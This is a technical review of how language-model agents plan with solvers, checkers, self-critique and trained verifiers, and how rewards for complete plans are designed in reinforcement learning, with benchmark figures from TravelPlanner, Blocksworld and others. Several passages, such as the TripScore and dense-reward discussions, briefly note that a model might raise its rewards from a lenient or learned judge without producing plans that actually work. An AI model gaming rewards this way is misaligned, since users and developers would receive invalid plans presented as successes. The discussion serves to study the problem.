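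Some systems look for missing constraints. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) asks the model which standard problem the request resembles. In one case, the model left out the rule that the flow into each point of a network must equal the flow out until it recognised the request as a maximum-flow problem. Matching a request to a familiar problem can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues traced 16% of the mistranslations they examined to familiar problems that didn't quite fit. For example, a model required a shopper to visit every market when the task was only to buy everything on a list. An agent can use a resemblance to find questions to ask, such as "Must the route visit every market?", but the resemblance alone is a poor reason to add a constraint.

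*TACIT* (2026) uses optimisation and a language model to recover rules missing from a problem's specification. In one staffing problem, the missing rule was that employees 3 and 5 must not work on the same day. The optimisation step derived this rule for day 7 only, and the language model then extended it to every day.

A developer can keep a model from putting its own answer into the program by hiding the data from it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* replaced names, times and durations with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the text in which the model tried to solve the problem itself, and accuracy didn't fall. Warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter of it. The researchers tried placeholders only on calendar and meeting tasks, where the data is easy to separate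 from the rules.

Checking the returned plan against the original request catches omitted constraints if the checker knows about them. This check cannot catch an added constraint that made the solver return no plan. Voboril and Szeider's test program has the same limit because it examines only the solutions that a new specification produces. To look for added constraints, an agent would need to test the specification on plans it knows are valid and see whether the solver accepts them.

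### Cost and coverage compared with direct planning

In Hao and colleagues' system, a TravelPlanner request took about four minutes and cost $0.74 with GPT-4. The solver took 38 seconds of that time on average, and the model spent most of the rest writing code. An organisation that handles many similar requests would spend less time and money on each, because one specification can serve all of them and an expert needs to check it only once. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the agent that improves specifications cost $0.22 per kind of problem.

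GPT-4 with a solver and a JSON summary completed 98.9% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. AutoRefine reached 80.6% in 2026 without hand-written constraint code, which is still well below that. But a solver helps less, or not at all, on tasks that reasoning models already handle well. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) compared writing a program with solving the problem directly on calendars, meetings, trips and logic puzzles. Writing a program did worse in 12 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

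Huang and colleagues found that direct planning did better overall, with and without the added constraint, but Gemini 3 Flash solved more of the small constrained block problems when it wrote formal specifications. Jiang and colleagues report that their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, used with a planner, scored 78.0% on logistics tasks, while Claude 4.6 scored 56.1% when planning directly. On block-stacking problems with disguised names, the scores were 87.3% and 60.5%. However, Jiang and colleagues count a specification as successful if the planner can solve it, so the scores may include specifications that misstate the task.

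Solvers can also be slower than language models at finding a plan. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two planning domains, in about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward, with a limit of 300 seconds, solved 27.1% in one domain and 14.6% in the other. The researchers chose problems that are difficult for classical planners, so the problems are not typical, but they show that a solver may time out on a feasible request for which a language model can find a plan.

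A language model with programming tools can also write its own search program. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), coding agents wrote schedulers that improved on the best known solutions to all ten problems in one family, but a method based on the commercial solver CP Optimizer did better on another family. The agents designed search rules for each family and used CP-SAT to solve parts of the problem and to compute bounds on how good a solution could be. Custom search rules can find excellent schedules but cannot prove that none exists.

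## Checking a draft plan before acting on it

An agent that has no solver can still check its whole plan before it books anything. Usually, the agent drafts a plan, a checker reports any problems, and the agent revises the draft or writes a new one. This repeats until the checker accepts a plan or the agent reaches a limit on the number of drafts.

The checker can be the model that wrote the draft, a separately trained model, or ordinary code. A self-check is the easiest to set up, and it can cover requirements that are hard to program, such as whether a day would be too tiring for small children. But a model that misread the request when drafting may misread it again when checking. A separately trained model may not make the same mistakes, though it can only recognise errors that its training prepared it for. Code adds correctly and gives the same answer every time. A checker is sound if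 it never accepts a plan that breaks a constraint. Only code can guarantee this, and only for the constraints that someone has written into it.

### A check that reports the remaining slack

Suppose two people ask an agent to plan a night in another city for at most $620. In the agent's draft, their train arrives at 11:40. They visit a museum from 12:30 to 14:30, check in at a hotel from 15:00 to 15:15, have dinner from 18:00 to 19:30 and go to a concert at 20:00.

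The agent should first list every constraint, including those that come from the booking data, such as the earliest check-in time. It should write this list from the request and the data, because a list based on the draft may omit whatever the draft ignored. Code can then add up the costs and test each transition. If B is the budget and the plan contains nᵢ units of item i at price cᵢ, then

budget slack = B − Σ nᵢcᵢ

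If activity i ends at eᵢ, the journey to the next activity takes dᵢ and that activity starts at sᵢ₊₁, then

transition slack = sᵢ₊₁ − (eᵢ + dᵢ)

A negative value means that the plan breaks the constraint.

| Check | Calculation | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $620 − (trains $180 + hotel $190 + museum $40 + dinner $90 + concert $100 + local transport $10) | $10 |
| Station to museum | 12:30 − (11:40 + 35 min) | 15 min |
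| Museum to hotel | 15:00 − (14:30 + 20 min) | 10 min |
| Hotel to dinner | 18:00 − (15:15 + 25 min) | 140 min |
| Dinner to concert | 20:00 − (19:30 + 40 min) | −10 min |

The travellers would arrive ten minutes late for the concert. A taxi would take 25 minutes instead of 40, but if it costs $18, the trip goes $8 over budget. Moving dinner to 17:30 costs nothing and gets them there 20 minutes early. The agent can find this fix from the slack column, which shows plenty of time before dinner and very little money to spare, but not from the message "late for the concert" alone. The agent also has to rerun every check after each revision, since a fix in one place can use up the slack in another.

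A language model can read opening hours from a web page, but it should use code for arithmetic. Models can get the totals of their own plans wrong, as GPT-5.2-pro did in ConstraintBench.

### How a checker's errors accumulate

Let p be the probability that a draft is good, a the probability that the checker accepts a good draft, and b the probability that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted plans that are good is

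pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.3, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, the checker accepts a good plan on 28.5% of drafts and a bad one on 14%. About 67% of accepted plans are therefore good, compared with 30% of unchecked drafts, but a third of the plans that reach the user are still wrong.

More attempts don't improve the share of accepted plans that are good. If the agent writes up to five independent drafts and stops at the first acceptance, it returns a good plan 63% of the time, a bad plan 31% and nothing 6%. The share falls on harder requests. With p = 0.05 and the same checker, it is only 20%.

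For an infeasible request, the probability p that a draft is good is zero, so any plan the checker accepts is a false plan. If the checker accepts a bad draft with probability b, the probability that it accepts at least one of n independent drafts is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

| Share of bad plans accepted | False plan after 1 draft | After 5 drafts | After 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
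| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Retrying against an unsound checker therefore produces false plans, and an agent that retries more produces more of them. Real drafts are not independent. If all five drafts contain the same flaw and the checker treats it the same way each time, the probability of accepting a false plan stays at 20%. Feedback can raise that probability, because each revision removes violations that the checker reports. Since the request is impossible, the only plans that can pass are those whose violations the checker misses.

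### GPT-4 as its own checker

Early tests of self-checking gave poor results. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and check plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, with a limit of 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single draft, 55 when it checked its own drafts, and 88 when VAL, a standard plan validator, checked them instead. When checking its own work, GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, but 38 of those were wrong.

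The researchers report that GPT-4 accepted 84% of bad plans, but this figure is inflated because they counted only the last draft for each problem. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so most last drafts are ones GPT-4 accepted. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 18.6% of the bad ones and 84.5% of the good ones.

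With those rates and p = 0.4, the formula predicts that 75% of accepted plans would be good, but in the 2023 loop only 59% were. The two studies may have used different mixes of plans. Another likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. The loop finishes the easy ones early, but on a problem that GPT-4 rarely solves, or can't solve because the request is infeasible, GPT-4 keeps producing bad drafts until the checker accepts one.

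A checker can also be too strict. Stechly and colleagues tested graph colouring, in which connected points must get different colours, much as overlapping meetings must get different rooms. GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of the correct colourings it judged. When it checked its own answers, its success rate fell from 16% to 2%, because it discarded correct answers and then wrote worse ones.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a sound checker and many attempts matter more than what the feedback contains. Their graph-colouring results support this. With a sound checker, GPT-4 succeeded 34% to 38% of the time when it received feedback and 40% when it tried the original prompt up to 15 times. However, detailed feedback can help on some tasks. In Blocksworld, success was 60% when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error.

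Inaccurate feedback can do as much harm as good. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote plans for TravelPlanner and GPT-4-Turbo revised them. Four rounds of feedback from hand-written rules raised the complete-plan rate from 7.2% to 13.9%. The rate ended at 6.7% with feedback from GPT-4-Turbo and at 7.2% with random feedback. In the first round, feedback from the rules improved 46% of the plans and made 1% worse, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's feedback improved 34% and made 25% worse.

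### Drafts from a model, verdicts from code

In response to these results, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo systems, in which a large language model (LLM) suggests plans and external critics judge them. Hard critics are sound programs that test constraints such as timing and resources. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can be LLMs themselves. A controller combines the critics' comments into one prompt for the next draft, and the system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it.

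The researchers argued that, for an algorithm, checking a plan is easier than making one, but that this isn't necessarily true for a language model, which they thought mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data. They also preferred critics to solvers. Each critic can test one kind of constraint without searching for a plan, so developers can add critics for requirements that a solver's language can't express.

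In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the proposal on three tasks from Natural Plan and on TravelPlanner with all the travel information supplied. The loop ran for up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
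| Trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the agents could check an answer with the code that would later score it. That makes their scores hard to compare with those of agents that had one attempt and no such help. A developer with a new kind of request would have to write the critics first. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that, after small corrections such as fixing function calls, worked as well as the benchmark's code.

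Every plan the system returns is described as guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what the critics test. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic only checks for conflicts of time and place, so a plan to see just one friend would pass.

### Self-checks that trace every action

Early attempts at self-checking failed partly because of their instructions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told models to check a plan one action at a time. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the resulting state. The researchers then removed parts of these instructions and measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro solved Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks.

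| Instructions for the self-check | First draft correct | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and the three steps | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The three steps without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action", without the steps or rules | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| A general request to reason through the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The general request had almost no effect, even though it used the same model. Writing out each state probably helps because models often lose track of what earlier actions changed. Adding worked examples and a majority vote over five checks raised the final score to 84.6%, but required about 14 model calls per problem instead of six.

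On the smaller problems from PlanBench, self-checking with a vote raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% without a vote. On a harder set of delivery problems, Gemini rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. Even with VAL's feedback it reached only 38.8%, so the main limit there was the quality of the drafts.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones can be far better judges. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether PlanBench plans were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even at its low reasoning setting, while GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans. At that rate, if it checked five independent drafts for an infeasible request, it would accept at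 least one about 2.5% of the time, compared with 67% in the earlier example.

Adding a formal tool made GPT-5 less accurate. GPT-5 translated each plan for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can violate a stated property. With this method, 6.9% of the plans got no verdict, and 95.9% of the remaining verdicts were correct. The model checker applied its rules exactly, but some of GPT-5's translations did not match the plans.

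GPT-5's result contradicts the claim that language models can't verify plans, at least for short plans with explicit rules. It doesn't show that a model can judge its own drafts equally well, because Ramani and colleagues supplied the plans. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the reasoning model's developers observed that even advanced models that produce good solutions often struggle to judge them reliably without a known answer, so they added training in self-verification. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also found that a critic didn't improve on a plain step-by-step agent, though they used older models.

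A self-check is therefore most useful when the prompt states all the rules and the model works through them in order. It can't show that a museum is closed if the agent never looked up the opening hours, and it can't catch a broken constraint that the model left out of its list.

Bohnet and colleagues tested no infeasible problems, so their gains don't show that self-checking is safe when no plan exists. Most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model had accepted, which is the kind of error that produces false plans.

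### ATLAS and a verdict of "unsat"

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, combined a checker with further searches, in work that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. A search agent collects travel options and a constraint manager lists what the plan must satisfy, including rules the traveller didn't state. A planner then drafts an itinerary. The checker, another language model, returns one of three verdicts:

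- "valid" accepts the plan
- "invalid" sends it back to the planner with comments
- "unsat" means that no plan can work with the options found so far

After an "unsat" verdict, a search advisor tried to identify what was missing. In one example, the chosen cities had no private room that accepted children under ten, so the advisor suggested looking in another city. The system allowed up to three checks after each search and up to ten further searches.

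With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS completed 44.4% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, compared with 23.3% for the best rival system with the same model. On the 1,000 test requests, the figures were 35.0% and 22.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4, ATLAS had a smaller lead on the validation set, completing 23.3% of requests compared with 14.4% for the best rival.

Checking accounts for less than half of the improvement over a simple search followed by a plan. That simpler method completed 20.6% of the validation requests. One check raised this to 29.4%, three checks raised it to 31.1%, and further searches raised it to 44.4%. Without the constraint manager's list of constraints, the share of plans that met all of the user's constraints fell by 14.4 percentage points. When an agent lacks a suitable hotel, revising the plan again wastes attempts, and the "unsat" verdict gives it a reason to stop and search.

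That verdict is a model's opinion about the options found so far. It lacks the certainty of a solver's `unsat`, which proves that no plan can meet the specification. Every TravelPlanner request has a solution, so the benchmark can't show what ATLAS does when none exists. Its results with Gemini suggest that ATLAS may deliver an invalid plan in that case, since it delivered a plan for all 1,000 test requests and 650 of those plans broke at least one constraint. Either the checker accepted them or the system ran out of attempts and delivered them anyway. A safer design would withhold any plan that its checker had not accepted.

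ATLAS did much better with accurate outside feedback. In a test with live web searches, the researchers told each agent which constraints its plan had broken. Over three turns, ATLAS's complete-plan rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9%, while a plain step-by-step agent given the same kind of feedback reached 58.9%. In ordinary use, that feedback would have to come from code or from a traveller who noticed the mistakes.

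### Trained verifiers and rankings

A separately trained verifier is an option for constraints that are hard to program. *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph, with steps as nodes and the links between them as edges. It automatically adds errors to correct plans and uses the results to train a neural network that scores the whole plan, each step and each link. A low score on a link shows where the language model should revise, and in the paper's experiments this feedback helped the model correct its plans.

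Damaging plans automatically is an easy way to produce labelled examples, but a language model's real mistakes may look different. A travel plan can also be over budget even when every step and link looks normal, so code should still check the totals. *GNNVerifier* judges a plan before anyone carries it out, and its developers suggest adding signals from real tool calls, which could reveal, for example, that a flight has sold out. A learned verifier is not guaranteed to be sound, whether an agent uses it to check drafts or a developer uses it to provide rewards in training.

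A model can also compare drafts without deciding whether any of them is valid. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models at solving problems, verifying solutions, and ranking candidate plans as a heuristic. One task was to assign university classes to rooms. On the easy problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7.3% and judged feasibility correctly in 57.3% of cases, but it picked the better of two plans 75.3% of the time. GPT-4o picked the better plan 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance.

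Li and colleagues conclude that language models are much better at comparing plans than at producing them. The advantage was small on travel plans, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 chose the better plan 55% and 58% of the time. They judged single travel plans correctly 45.5% and 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing on a set with equal numbers of good and bad plans. Fitness plans had fewer interacting constraints, and both models judged more than 80% of them correctly.

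Ranking can help an agent decide which draft to develop further, but not when to stop. The top-ranked plan may still be unusable, and always is when no plan can meet all the constraints.

### When every draft fails

A sound checker prevents false plans, as far as its list of constraints is complete, but a series of rejections doesn't prove that a request is impossible. In Gundawar and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no accepted plan after ten rounds for 75% of the TravelPlanner requests, all of which were feasible. Suppose that 10% of an agent's requests are infeasible and that it fails on 75% of the others. After a failure, the probability that the request is infeasible is

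0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 13%

The ten failed rounds have barely changed the odds that the request is infeasible. Even if the agent completed 90% of feasible requests, only 53% of its failures would be on infeasible requests. An agent in this position should report that it found no plan in ten attempts, not that no plan exists.

A simple bound can sometimes show that no plan will work. Suppose that, for the trip above, the cheapest train tickets cost $180, the cheapest room $190 and the concert tickets $100. Any plan that includes all three costs at least $470. If the budget is $450, the agent can rule out every itinerary with one addition, provided that it has seen all the trains and rooms on offer.

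## Rewarding complete plans in training

The code that checks an agent's drafts can also score its plans during training, so that the agent writes better first drafts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the outputs that earned high rewards more likely. A reward is checkable if a program can compute it from the output, for example by adding up prices or comparing start times. Checkable rewards don't require a reference answer for each request, which suits planning because a feasible request often has many good plans.

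### How a group of plans becomes a training signal

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G plans for the same request, and the reward program gives them scores r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of plan i is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a plan more likely if the plan's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each step. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the training program maximises the average of

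min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. Raising the probability of a token in a good plan by more than a factor of 1 + ε therefore gains nothing.

Suppose a request has ten constraints, and the model writes four plans that meet nine, eight, nine and six of them. A strict reward gives 1 to a complete plan and 0 to any other, so all four plans score 0. Because every score equals the group's average, no plan has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the group.

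A graded reward scores each plan by the share of constraints it meets. The four plans then score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so their advantages are +0.82, 0, +0.82 and −1.63. Training reinforces the two plans that scored 0.9, although each still breaks a constraint. All the tokens in a plan share its advantage, so the hotel that broke the budget becomes more likely along with the good choices.

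The problem remains when one of the model's plans is complete. In the next table, one plan is complete, two miss one constraint each, and one misses four. The last column shows the graded score plus a bonus of 1 for completeness.

| Constraints met | Advantage, strict reward | Advantage, graded reward | Advantage, graded reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.69 |
| 9 of 10 | −0.58 | +0.33 | −0.37 |
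| 9 of 10 | −0.58 | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| 6 of 10 | −0.58 | −1.67 | −0.94 |

The purely graded reward still reinforces the near misses. With the bonus, the model learns to avoid them once it can write complete plans, and it still gets some guidance before then.

### Partial credit and the starting success rate

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, compared dense and sparse rewards on TravelPlanner. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 180 requests, with eight attempts at each. The agents had to find flights and hotels with tools and could use a calculator. The reward was

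r = s(λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

Here s is 1 if the plan has the required format and 0 if not. c is the share of commonsense rules the plan meets, and h is the share of the user's constraints it meets. C is 1 if the plan meets all the commonsense rules, H is 1 if it meets all the user's constraints, and P is 1 if it meets all of both. The dense reward sets every λ to 1, the category reward drops the first two terms, and the sparse reward keeps only the last term.

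The dense reward resembles the graded reward with a bonus. A complete plan scores 5, but a plan that misses one of four user constraints scores 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75.

The table gives complete-plan rates on the 1,000 test requests after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category | 13.3% | 44.1% |
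| Sparse | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Dense, then category, then sparse | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The smaller model needed partial credit, since all five of its runs with the sparse reward collapsed. Three of its five runs with the category reward also collapsed. If those three scored about zero, the other two averaged about 33%. For the larger model, chance variation between runs could explain the differences between rewards.

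Model size may matter less than how often the model succeeds before training. If it completes a plan with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one complete plan with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At the 32B model's starting rate of 0.6%, that is at most about 5% of groups, or eight or nine of the 180 requests in each pass. This was apparently enough for learning to start with a sparse reward, which gives a model nothing to learn from if it never succeeds.

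In *CARL*, Qi and colleagues got a different result with the same 8B model. Their standard reinforcement learning run also used a reward of 1 or 0, but it raised the complete-plan rate on 180 TravelPlanner requests from 2.2% to 45.0%. The prompt supplied all the travel information, and the model reasoned before answering, which Zhu and colleagues had not allowed. At a starting rate of 2.2%, up to 16% of groups contain a complete plan. An 8B model can therefore learn from a strict reward if the task is easy enough for it to succeed occasionally.

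The 32B results also suggest that partial credit can help a model meet more constraints without completing more plans. With the dense reward, the model met 74.2% of the users' constraints, compared with 60.8% with the sparse reward, yet it completed slightly fewer plans. The sparse runs varied too much for this to be firm evidence, but we would expect this pattern if rewarding single constraints led the model to improve plans that still fail.

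Zhu and colleagues argue that all their rewards have the same optimal policy, since a complete plan gets the highest score under each. This is true for a model that can complete every plan, but a weaker model may have to choose between completing 40% of plans and failing badly on the rest, or completing 35% and coming close on the rest. The sparse reward favours the first option, but the dense reward can favour the second. The dense reward would also give credit for a false plan when a request is infeasible, though TravelPlanner has no such requests.

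With longer training on the dense reward, the 8B model reached 56.4% and the 32B model 56.9%, while GPT-5 scored 21.2% without any training on the task. The 8B model came within 10% of the 32B model's best score with less than a third of the computation. Training reduced most other kinds of failure to below 10%, but budget overruns, which depend on the plan's total cost, remained one of the two most common failures for both models. The 8B model's other common failure was inventing places, and the 32B model's was choosing unsuitable accommodation, such as a hotel with too long a minimum stay.

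### Helping a model learn from a strict reward

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept an all-or-nothing reward in *DeepTravel* but changed other parts of the training. They built an AI travel agent for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and trained it on stored travel data so that prices and timetables stayed the same between attempts.

Two verifiers, both DeepSeek-R1 with written grading rules, determine the reward. The first checks whether the whole plan makes sense in its order of events, its geography and its response to the request. If the plan fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise the second verifier compares the plan with each tool response in turn, which can catch errors such as a train time that differs from the search result. The reward is 1 only if every comparison passes.

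Three measures reduce the number of wasted groups:

- Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on about 1,100 successful examples from DeepSeek-R1.
- The training program skips groups in which the rewards barely differ.
- If every attempt at a request fails, the program stores the request and tries it again later, when the model may have improved.

The reinforcement learning stage used about 500 requests. On the hardest test requests with user constraints, Qwen3-8B improved from 5.4% to 21.4% and Qwen3-32B from 9.0% to 35.8%. The 8B result fell to 8.8% without the stored requests and to 10.8% without the per-turn verifier, but only to 20.8% without the whole-plan verifier.

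The verifiers used in training also graded these tests, so a model trained without one of them was at a disadvantage. Human evaluators gave the full 8B system a pass rate of 70%, compared with 58% without the per-turn verifier and 66% without the stored requests. Their ratings are therefore stronger evidence for checking each tool response than for retrying failed requests.

Ning and colleagues also report that 82.6% of itineraries passed in a three-month test with real users. An itinerary was supposed to meet all seven of their criteria to pass, yet the rate for one of them, meeting personal requirements, was only 76.6%. The pass rate can't exceed the rate for a single criterion if both cover the same itineraries, so the two figures must cover different itineraries or the test must have applied a looser rule.

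*CARL* adds a second reward that doesn't depend on completing a plan. For a request x and a plan y, the total is

R = T + α · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without its constraints))

T is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the training program removes the constraints from the prompt. If the model would write almost the same plan without the constraint "no flights", it gets little reward from this term.

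With only 45 training requests, this raised the TravelPlanner result from 45.0% with standard reinforcement learning to 56.1%, as mentioned earlier. The share of plans that met every user constraint rose from 48.9% to 59.4%. On Blocksworld the gain was smaller, from 73.8% to 77.2%.

The extra reward can also provide a training signal when every plan in a group fails. On Blocksworld, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned nothing from the strict reward alone but gradually improved when the extra reward was added. A control experiment suggests that the constraints in particular matter. When Qi and colleagues removed the goal instead of the constraints, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 70.4%, lower than with standard training.

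### Feasibility first, quality second

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, put a gate before partial credit. They work at the travel company Trip.com and trained on 3,493 requests from its users, with suitable flights, hotels and attractions already in the prompt. The reward is

R = F + C + w₃Q + w₄U

F covers format, including whether names and times match the supplied data. C covers commonsense rules such as opening hours and the order of events. A plan scores −3 if it fails on format, 0 if it passes format but breaks a commonsense rule, and at least 2 if it passes both, so an infeasible plan can never outscore a feasible one. Only plans that pass both checks earn credit for quality, Q, and for the user's preferences, U.

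The gate provides less guidance than a score for each constraint. If four plans have the right format but break different commonsense rules, they all score 0, so the model learns nothing about which was closest to passing. The model can still learn from a group in which only some plans pass the format check.

Qu and colleagues set the weights with the help of 203 travel experts, who compared 1,468 pairs of feasible plans. During training they used only the rule-based parts of the reward, because a model might learn to raise its scores from a language-model judge instead of improving its plans.

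Multiplying the two published pass rates gives the share of plans that got through the gate:

| Model and training | Requests with set preferences | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised training | 77.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 75.6% | 70.4% |

Supervised training, in which a model imitates example plans, improved feasibility almost as much as GRPO on requests with set preferences. For the 8B model, training on selected samples of the model's own output did slightly better than GRPO on those requests, at 69.8% compared with 68.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

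This gate also leaves out the budget, which Qu and colleagues treat as one of the user's preferences, so a plan can be over budget and still count as feasible. That may suit a website where people browse for ideas, but an agent that can spend money on a company card would need the budget in the gate.

In an online comparison, users accepted 16.1% of the trained 14B model's itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the company's previous closed model. Acceptance does not measure joint feasibility, however, because a user may like a plan without noticing that a connection is too short.

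### Tasks with one best answer

The training experiment in PlanningBench changed the tasks instead of the form of the reward. Zhao and colleagues observed that a task with many acceptable answers often has a permissive checklist, so a model can earn rewards for a plan that doesn't work as a whole. They therefore preferred tasks with one best answer or a clearly defined optimum.

The workshop schedule described earlier is one such task. The plan must first minimise the number of unfinished batches, then minimise the largest difference in workload between shifts, and then follow tie-breaking rules. The checklist requires the six shifts to make 11, 11, 12, 12, 12 and 12 batches. If it only required each shift to stay within its limit of 12, the failed plan that finished one batch short would pass.

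Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 300 generated tasks, using eight attempts per task and up to 50 passes through the data. They compared it with models trained on similar amounts of other data, either generated tasks that put less emphasis on a best answer or tasks that 20 professional annotators wrote from scratch. The planning columns below give complete-plan rates, and the last column gives the average score on three instruction-following tests.

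| Training data | TravelPlanner | ChinaTravel | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.85% | 50.92% | 38.74% |
| Generated tasks with a clear best answer | 46.86% | 58.36% | 45.80% |
| Generated tasks with less emphasis on a best answer | not reported | not reported | 39.49% |
| Tasks written by people | 33.86% | 52.41% | 41.81% |

The TravelPlanner figures are equally weighted averages over the benchmark's training, validation and test sets, although these contain 45, 180 and 1,000 requests. On the test set alone, the complete-plan rate rose 12 points, from 35.72% to 47.93%, compared with 18 points in the average. The tasks written by people did not help on the test set, where they lowered the rate slightly, from 35.72% to 34.91%.

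The average share of individual requirements that the model met on TravelPlanner also rose, from 80.84% to 91.93%. The training data contained no TravelPlanner requests, but travel itineraries are one of the 30 or so kinds of task that PlanningBench can generate, so the test was not an entirely new kind of problem.

The main evidence for training on tasks with clear best answers is the comparison between the two sets of generated tasks. Training on the first set raised the average score on the instruction-following tests by 7.06 points, while training on the second raised it by only 0.75. About 70% of the first set's gain came from one test, Collie, which asks for text that meets exact constraints. Zhao and colleagues report this comparison only for instruction following, so it doesn't establish that clear best answers improve planning.

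The training records are consistent with the researchers' explanation. When tasks had clear best answers, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell fastest, and the share in which every attempt succeeded rose more steadily. The model seldom solved any of the other generated tasks in all its attempts. An earlier batch of about 1,000 generated tasks had produced no clear gains and made instruction following worse. The researchers attribute this to loose answers and lenient checking, but they acknowledge that the explanation needs more systematic experiments, because the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways.

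A reward that accepts only one answer, as with DeepPlanning's shopping carts, penalises other usable plans. For a family's weekend trip, a checker that accepts any plan meeting all the constraints together better matches what the user wants, provided it rejects plans that violate any of them.

### Training on checked steps

A reward for a whole plan does not show the model which step was wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) supplied that information with a supervised method called PDDL-Instruct.

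In the first phase, the model trains on correct and deliberately broken plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't allowed. In the second phase, it writes a plan as a chain of states and actions. To move a block, for example, it writes down where every block is, the action and the new arrangement. The validator VAL checks every step. The model then trains on the reasoning steps and their feedback, and afterwards on producing a correct final plan. The researchers repeated this cycle up to 15 times.

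The table gives the share of 100 test problems in each domain that Llama-3-8B solved. It got no feedback from VAL during the test.

| Training | Blocksworld | Blocksworld, disguised names | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both, with feedback of "valid" or "invalid" | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, with an explanation of each error | 94% | 64% | 79% |

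Both phases helped, and detailed feedback helped most when names were disguised. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, rising from 35% to 91% on Blocksworld. The results support giving the model a reason for each failure, at least where a validator can identify which condition an action breaks.

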